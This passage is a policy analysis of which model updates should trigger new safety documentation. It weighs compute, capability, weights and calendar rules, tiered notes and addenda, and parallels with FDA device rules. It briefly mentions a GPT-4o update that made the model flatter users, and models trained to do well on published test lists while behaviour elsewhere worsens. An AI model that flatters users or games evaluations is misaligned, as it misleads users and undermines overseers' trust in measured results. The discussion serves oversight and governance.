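*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a group of experts after California's governor vetoed an earlier safety bill, concludes that lawmakers should not rely on compute alone and should use it, if at all, as a first filter that is easy to apply. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI's comments on a draft of that report, supports combining compute with other measures. It warns that any threshold will become obsolete, so lawmakers need a quick way to update it.

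Companies often use something like the capability rule. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes "relative" assessments, which compare a new model with one the developer has already evaluated. The Forum considers these usually sufficient for models behind the frontier and for small improvements.

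METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) collects the different comparisons that other companies use. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, presumes its model is below a danger threshold if the model scores lower on public benchmarks than another organisation's model that is definitely below the threshold. Magic, a coding start-up, set a fixed score. Once its models exceed 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public coding test, it must put full tests for dangerous capabilities in place. Anyone with access to a model could check whether it exceeds that score, but a coding test provides only indirect evidence of danger.

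The clearest support for the weights rule comes from medicine. *A Practical SAFE-AI Framework for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (2025) recommends that companies treat any modification to a medical AI model as a new iteration, because even a minor update can bring back old biases or change how well the model works for some patients. It asks them to reapply the original measures but not to repeat the whole evaluation, which is much less than requiring a full card for every change.

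Much like the new-uses rule, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers significant changes in how people can use a model. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), on AI that controls robots and other machines, lists new tasks, users and tools among the changes that can make an old safety claim lapse. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) support the safeguards rule in *Silent Updates*. They would count a large shift in refusals as a substantial change even if the model became no more capable.

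The California experts considered thresholds based on a model's impact, such as its number of commercial users. They cited the EU's Digital Services Act, which sets stricter rules for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. But developers know their user numbers only after release, and the maker of a freely downloadable model may never know them.

Anthropic's Risk Reports and the EU code's six-monthly updates both follow a regular schedule. Naver, a South Korean internet company, and Microsoft also set schedules, but for testing rather than publication. Naver aims to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance rises sixfold. Microsoft checks the models its framework covers at least every six months.

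The California experts suggest asking when a quantity can be measured, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can verify it. No proposed quantity does well on all three. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but outsiders can rarely check the estimate. They can check benchmark scores, but only once the model exists. The experts also cite an earlier AI policy in New York to warn that a rule may achieve little if companies alone decide whether it covers them.

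### The rules applied to six releases

In the table, "yes" means the rule requires a full card. "Too much" means a shorter document would have been enough, and "too little" means the rule requires nothing even though some documentation was needed. "Unclear" means there is not enough public information to decide. The first row gives a judgement of what each release needed.

| Rule | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 nano | Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | GPT-5.1 | System prompt change only |
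|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What seems warranted | Card | Results in GPT-4.1's card | Card | Short comparison | Short comparison | Note |
| Compute | Unclear | Probably no; too little | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No; too little |
| Capability gain | Yes | Probably no; too little | Yes | No; too little | Unclear | Probably no; too little |
| Weights | Yes | Yes; too much | Yes | Yes; too much | Yes; too much | No; too little |
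| New uses | Not until May; too little | No; too little | Yes, within days | No; too little | Probably no; too little | No; too little |
| Safeguards | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Probably no; too little | Probably yes; too much | Unclear |
| Users | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes; too much | Probably yes; too much | Yes in ChatGPT; too much |
| Calendar | Within six months | Within six months | Perhaps never; too little | Probably never; too little | Within six months | Within six months |

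The compute rule gives no clear result for four of the six releases because neither OpenAI nor Google has published the compute figures. The weights rule gives a clear result for all six, but it requires too much documentation for three of them.

Whether GPT-4.1 exceeds the capability rule's limit depends on which earlier model it is compared with. On SWE-bench Verified, it scored 16.6 points higher than GPT-4.5, the last general model OpenAI had documented, and that gap is well over the limit. It scored only 5.3 points higher than o3-mini, which OpenAI had also documented. If the rule used the best documented score on each test, OpenAI could have used o3-mini's score to keep this benchmark from triggering a report.

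A fixed reporting calendar suits models that stay in use for a long time, but it can miss short-lived versions. Google replaced the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro after six weeks. If a developer reports every six months on the models in use that day, a version that lasts six weeks has only about a 23% chance of being included. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users lasted about five days and would have had a 3% chance.

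The weights and users rules would have required a full card for the GPT-4o update, but that card would have repeated expensive tests for biological weapons and might still have omitted flattery. All seven rules share a weakness, since each requires either a full card or nothing.

### Notes, addenda and full cards

A tiered scheme matches the size of the document to the size of the change. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers:

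1. **Component trigger.** The developer changes a system prompt, filter, tool, routing rule or similar part. It must log the change publicly within a fixed time.
2. **Drift trigger.** The model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift by more than a set amount. The developer must update its documentation.
3. **Capability trigger.** Benchmark scores or refusals change by more than a set amount, or a dangerous ability appears for the first time. The developer must carry out a full re-evaluation.

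The proposed criteria leave the exact thresholds open. One practical version would require a note for every change, an addendum when a fixed list of tests shows a real difference, and a full card when a model reaches a new capability level or has no earlier card to amend. Under this version, the system prompt change would get a note. GPT-5.1 would get an addendum, which is what OpenAI published for it, and GPT-4.1 would get a card that included results for GPT-4.1 nano.

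Tiers would not have solved the GPT-4o problem, because an addendum would also have needed a test for flattery. Drift tests are better at catching changes that are easy to observe. One of Abraham and Bucknall's examples is a model that becomes less reliable at producing output in a required format, much as GPT-4 did with code in 2023.

The threshold for a real difference should also account for the number of scores being compared. Suppose the fixed list has 40 independent scores and the developer owes an addendum whenever one of them moves by an amount that chance alone would produce 5% of the time. An update that changed nothing would still have an 87% chance of requiring an addendum. Lowering the 5% threshold for each score to about 0.125% reduces that chance to 5%, but the tests then need more prompts to detect small declines.

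Other proposals from 2026 suggest what the documents should contain. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* recommends comparing each new version with the previous one, with dated evidence that readers can trace back to earlier versions. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* would require US government agencies to give notice, update their documentation and explain the expected effects when a model changes materially. It would treat a change as material if it significantly affects outcomes, reasoning or the people concerned. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* would have developers run targeted tests after minor changes and re-evaluate the system after changes to core behaviour or exposure to hazards.

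Companies often neglect the tier that takes the least work. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine developers and found that eight kept public release notes but only two flagged changes relevant to safety. Seven of the nine published safety scores, so many developers already do the harder part. One researcher rated the developers, though a co-author then audited the evidence. The ratings reflect only public information, and a company may keep careful records that it doesn't publish.

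### How other industries treat a changed product

Abraham and Bucknall point out that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for changed products, without claiming that AI carries the same risks. Under US aviation rules, a design change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability or anything else that bears on airworthiness, and major otherwise. Engineers can usually work out which parts of an aircraft a new seat affects, but a developer that retrains a chatbot often cannot predict which behaviours will change. It then has to test the chatbot before it can classify the change.

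Medical devices are a closer comparison because some already contain AI that their makers retrain. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a "predetermined change control plan" with a device. The plan sets out the intended changes, how the maker will test them and what results are acceptable. According to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), changes that follow the plan need no new submission, and the FDA recommends that makers record failed versions and keep them out of use.

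The maker of software that looks for strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it every quarter and release a new version only if it finds at least 92% of strokes in a test set. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) explains that such a plan can cover retraining, new kinds of input and slight changes in intended use. A new use or new risks would call for an ordinary review. The EU's AI Act also emphasises the purpose of high-risk systems. *Update Opacity* (2026) gives the example of a tool that used to support a human decision and now makes the decision itself, a change that requires a new assessment.

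This approach is hard to apply to a chatbot, which has no single intended use. People ask ChatGPT for legal advice, computer code and comfort, so nobody can write a single acceptance test that covers every use. Chatbots also change more often than medical devices. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's chat model six times in a year, while *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024) identifies only six devices whose makers had retrained the model, although the FDA had approved over 500 submissions for AI devices by 2022.

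The device rules are unsettled. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) notes that regulators designed approval for products that don't change, and *Data over dialogue* (2025) reports serious criticisms of the FDA's approach to changing devices. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), the FDA suggested in a 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices that makers could benchmark a modified device again.

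Small approved changes can also add up. In drug testing, "bio-creep" is the gradual decline that can follow when each new treatment only has to be about as good as the last. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) examines the same danger in medical software. If a rule lets each update score up to one point worse on a safety test, eight updates that each lose 0.9 points would follow the rule but leave the model 7.2 points worse. Comparing every update with the last fully documented version would reveal the decline, just as it reveals a slow rise in capability.

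The most useful idea to borrow is the plan. In each full card, a developer could state which changes it expects to make, which tests it will rerun, and how far a score may fall before it publishes an addendum. The plan would be useful even if it didn't cover every use of a chatbot. Outsiders could use it to check a decision not to report, and it could supply the definition of "substantially modified enough" that California requires from large developers. A mistake would do less harm than it does with medical devices, because a documentation rule doesn't delay anyone's treatment or require a regulator's permission.

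### Regulating the developer instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) argues that lawmakers should apply the law to companies instead of trying to decide what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and extend existing models, so a strict definition would require a large report for every tweak, while a looser one might miss the changes that matter. The paper's sample wording covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced, general-purpose AI.

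Such a developer might then have two duties. First, at regular intervals, it would disclose whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or deploying, and how it had looked for them. Second, between those reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to substantially increase capabilities or the risk of severe harm, whether the company called the change a new model, an update or a new product. The disclosures could go to the public or only to the government.

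Ball and Ramakrishnan's main evidence against a compute threshold is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from September 2024. It almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, but it outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. A rule based on the company would have covered o1-mini, and could also cover dangers that don't come from a released model, such as poor protection of an important algorithm against theft.

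Their proposal no longer needs the word "new", but it still depends on "substantial" and "major". OpenAI could have argued that GPT-4.1 brought no substantial capability gain because o3 was stronger, so the dispute over its missing card could still have happened under this scheme. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that measuring capabilities and risks would still be hard, but say that at least the difficulty would come from the subject and not from a poor definition. Because the scheme focuses on severe harm, it probably would not have required a report on the GPT-4o update.

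Another objection is that a small company can build a powerful model. The California experts gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. They warned that generic company thresholds, such as the number of employees, could miss important AI developers and catch large firms that are only experimenting with AI. A threshold based on AI spending would avoid catching those large firms but could still miss some important developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the largest developers will still need rules of their own, though they don't have a very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier.

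A related idea is a self-regulatory body for the industry. Under the version described in Lawfare, its rules would legally bind all frontier developers, who could appeal its decisions to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. Such a body might be able to update a definition of "substantially modified" faster than a legislature. Critics fear that the industry would control it, which is a serious concern because the body would decide how much the industry must disclose.

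### What more documentation would cost

Staff time depends mostly on the kind of test. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that developers can finish a relative assessment, which uses mostly automated benchmarks, within days. Tests for particular dangerous skills can take from a few days to a couple of weeks when a model is close to a threshold. Simulations of a whole attack, such as giving novices a laboratory task with and without the model's help, take far more resources. The Forum suggests that developers may do better to run these simulations periodically than for each release.

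Suppose light checks take three working days and fuller ones take ten. Running the fuller checks on all 42 of the models OpenAI named in a year would have taken 420 working days. Running them on ten models and light checks on the other 32 would have taken 196. These estimates leave out the time needed to write and review the reports, but developers already do much of the testing. The time required is therefore a good reason to divide releases into tiers, but it doesn't do much to justify publishing nothing.

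Delay does more harm when an update fixes a fault. If OpenAI had had to wait two weeks for a report before withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o, people would have used the faulty model for longer. A rule can avoid this by requiring only a note when a developer returns to an earlier, documented version. For other small updates, a note would hardly delay the release, and a few days of automated tests could run alongside the developer's own final checks. Long delays would mostly affect models with a new level of capability, where caution is easiest to justify.

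The number of reports could also grow quickly. An article on JD Supra cites a projection of about 30 models above California's compute threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. At the average length of the system cards Campsie and colleagues studied, 200 cards would come to about 6 million words. Few people would need to read them all. A hospital, for example, needs the documents on the model it uses, and a searchable log would help it find them. Only two of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's study offered release notes in a form software can read.

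Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if finding a dangerous property brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look for it. Anthropic made a similar point about its own old policy. GovAI explain that reaching a threshold could force the company to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause, which gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached one. Requiring a fixed list of tests for every update would reduce the temptation to avoid such findings, as would requiring only a short public document as the first consequence of a worrying result.

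### Renaming, splitting and staying under the line

A company can avoid a rule about new models by keeping the old name. DeepSeek offered developers "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model behind that name changed across ten documented releases. DeepSeek recorded those changes publicly, so this was not evasion, but a less open company could hide changes the same way. A rule should therefore apply to any change in the system people use, whatever its name. Reports also need to identify the exact version the developer tested. Abraham and Bucknall found that only Anthropic did this, and only partly.

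Developers can avoid documentation by splitting one large update into several small ones only if the rule compares each version with the one before. A fixed baseline prevents this but has a drawback. In discussing how companies judge added risk, Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) explains that a fixed baseline is consistent but could hold back a careful company whose rivals accept weaker safeguards. A moving baseline adapts to what others do but may allow "risk creep". The choice is difficult when it could delay or cancel a release, but it matters much less when the consequence is publishing test results, which hardly puts a company at a disadvantage.

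Developers may be able to stay under a compute threshold by choosing which operations to count. Suppose a final training run takes 8 × 10^25 operations, and the developer uses another 3 × 10^25 to generate artificial training data for it. The total is above California's threshold only if the operations used to generate the data count. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the same question about failed runs that a developer restarts from an earlier point. Regulators can settle each question in advance, but training methods change quickly, and states might settle the same question differently.

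A company could also let somebody else make the change. *More on SB 53* points out that California's law does not specify whose modifications to a model require its original developer to produce a new report. If a contractor or partner retrains the model on the developer's behalf, a rule should count that work as the developer's own, because the developer can answer for it. A developer cannot reasonably answer for changes that strangers make to a model it has released for download.

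If the threshold is based on a company's spending, the company might avoid it by dividing its research between subsidiaries, for instance by splitting $1.6 billion into two budgets of $800 million. Courts and regulators have dealt with this tactic before. Banking rules, for example, can treat companies under common control as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that so few companies work at the frontier that an attempt to split one would be obvious.

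Fixed tests are easier to game without anyone noticing, because a developer could train a model to do well on the published list while its behaviour elsewhere gets worse. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or giving qualified outsiders a set that the developer cannot see, though they expect this only to reduce the problem. Outsiders also need permission to test, and six of the nine developers have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or competing uses in ways that could discourage independent evaluation. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith.
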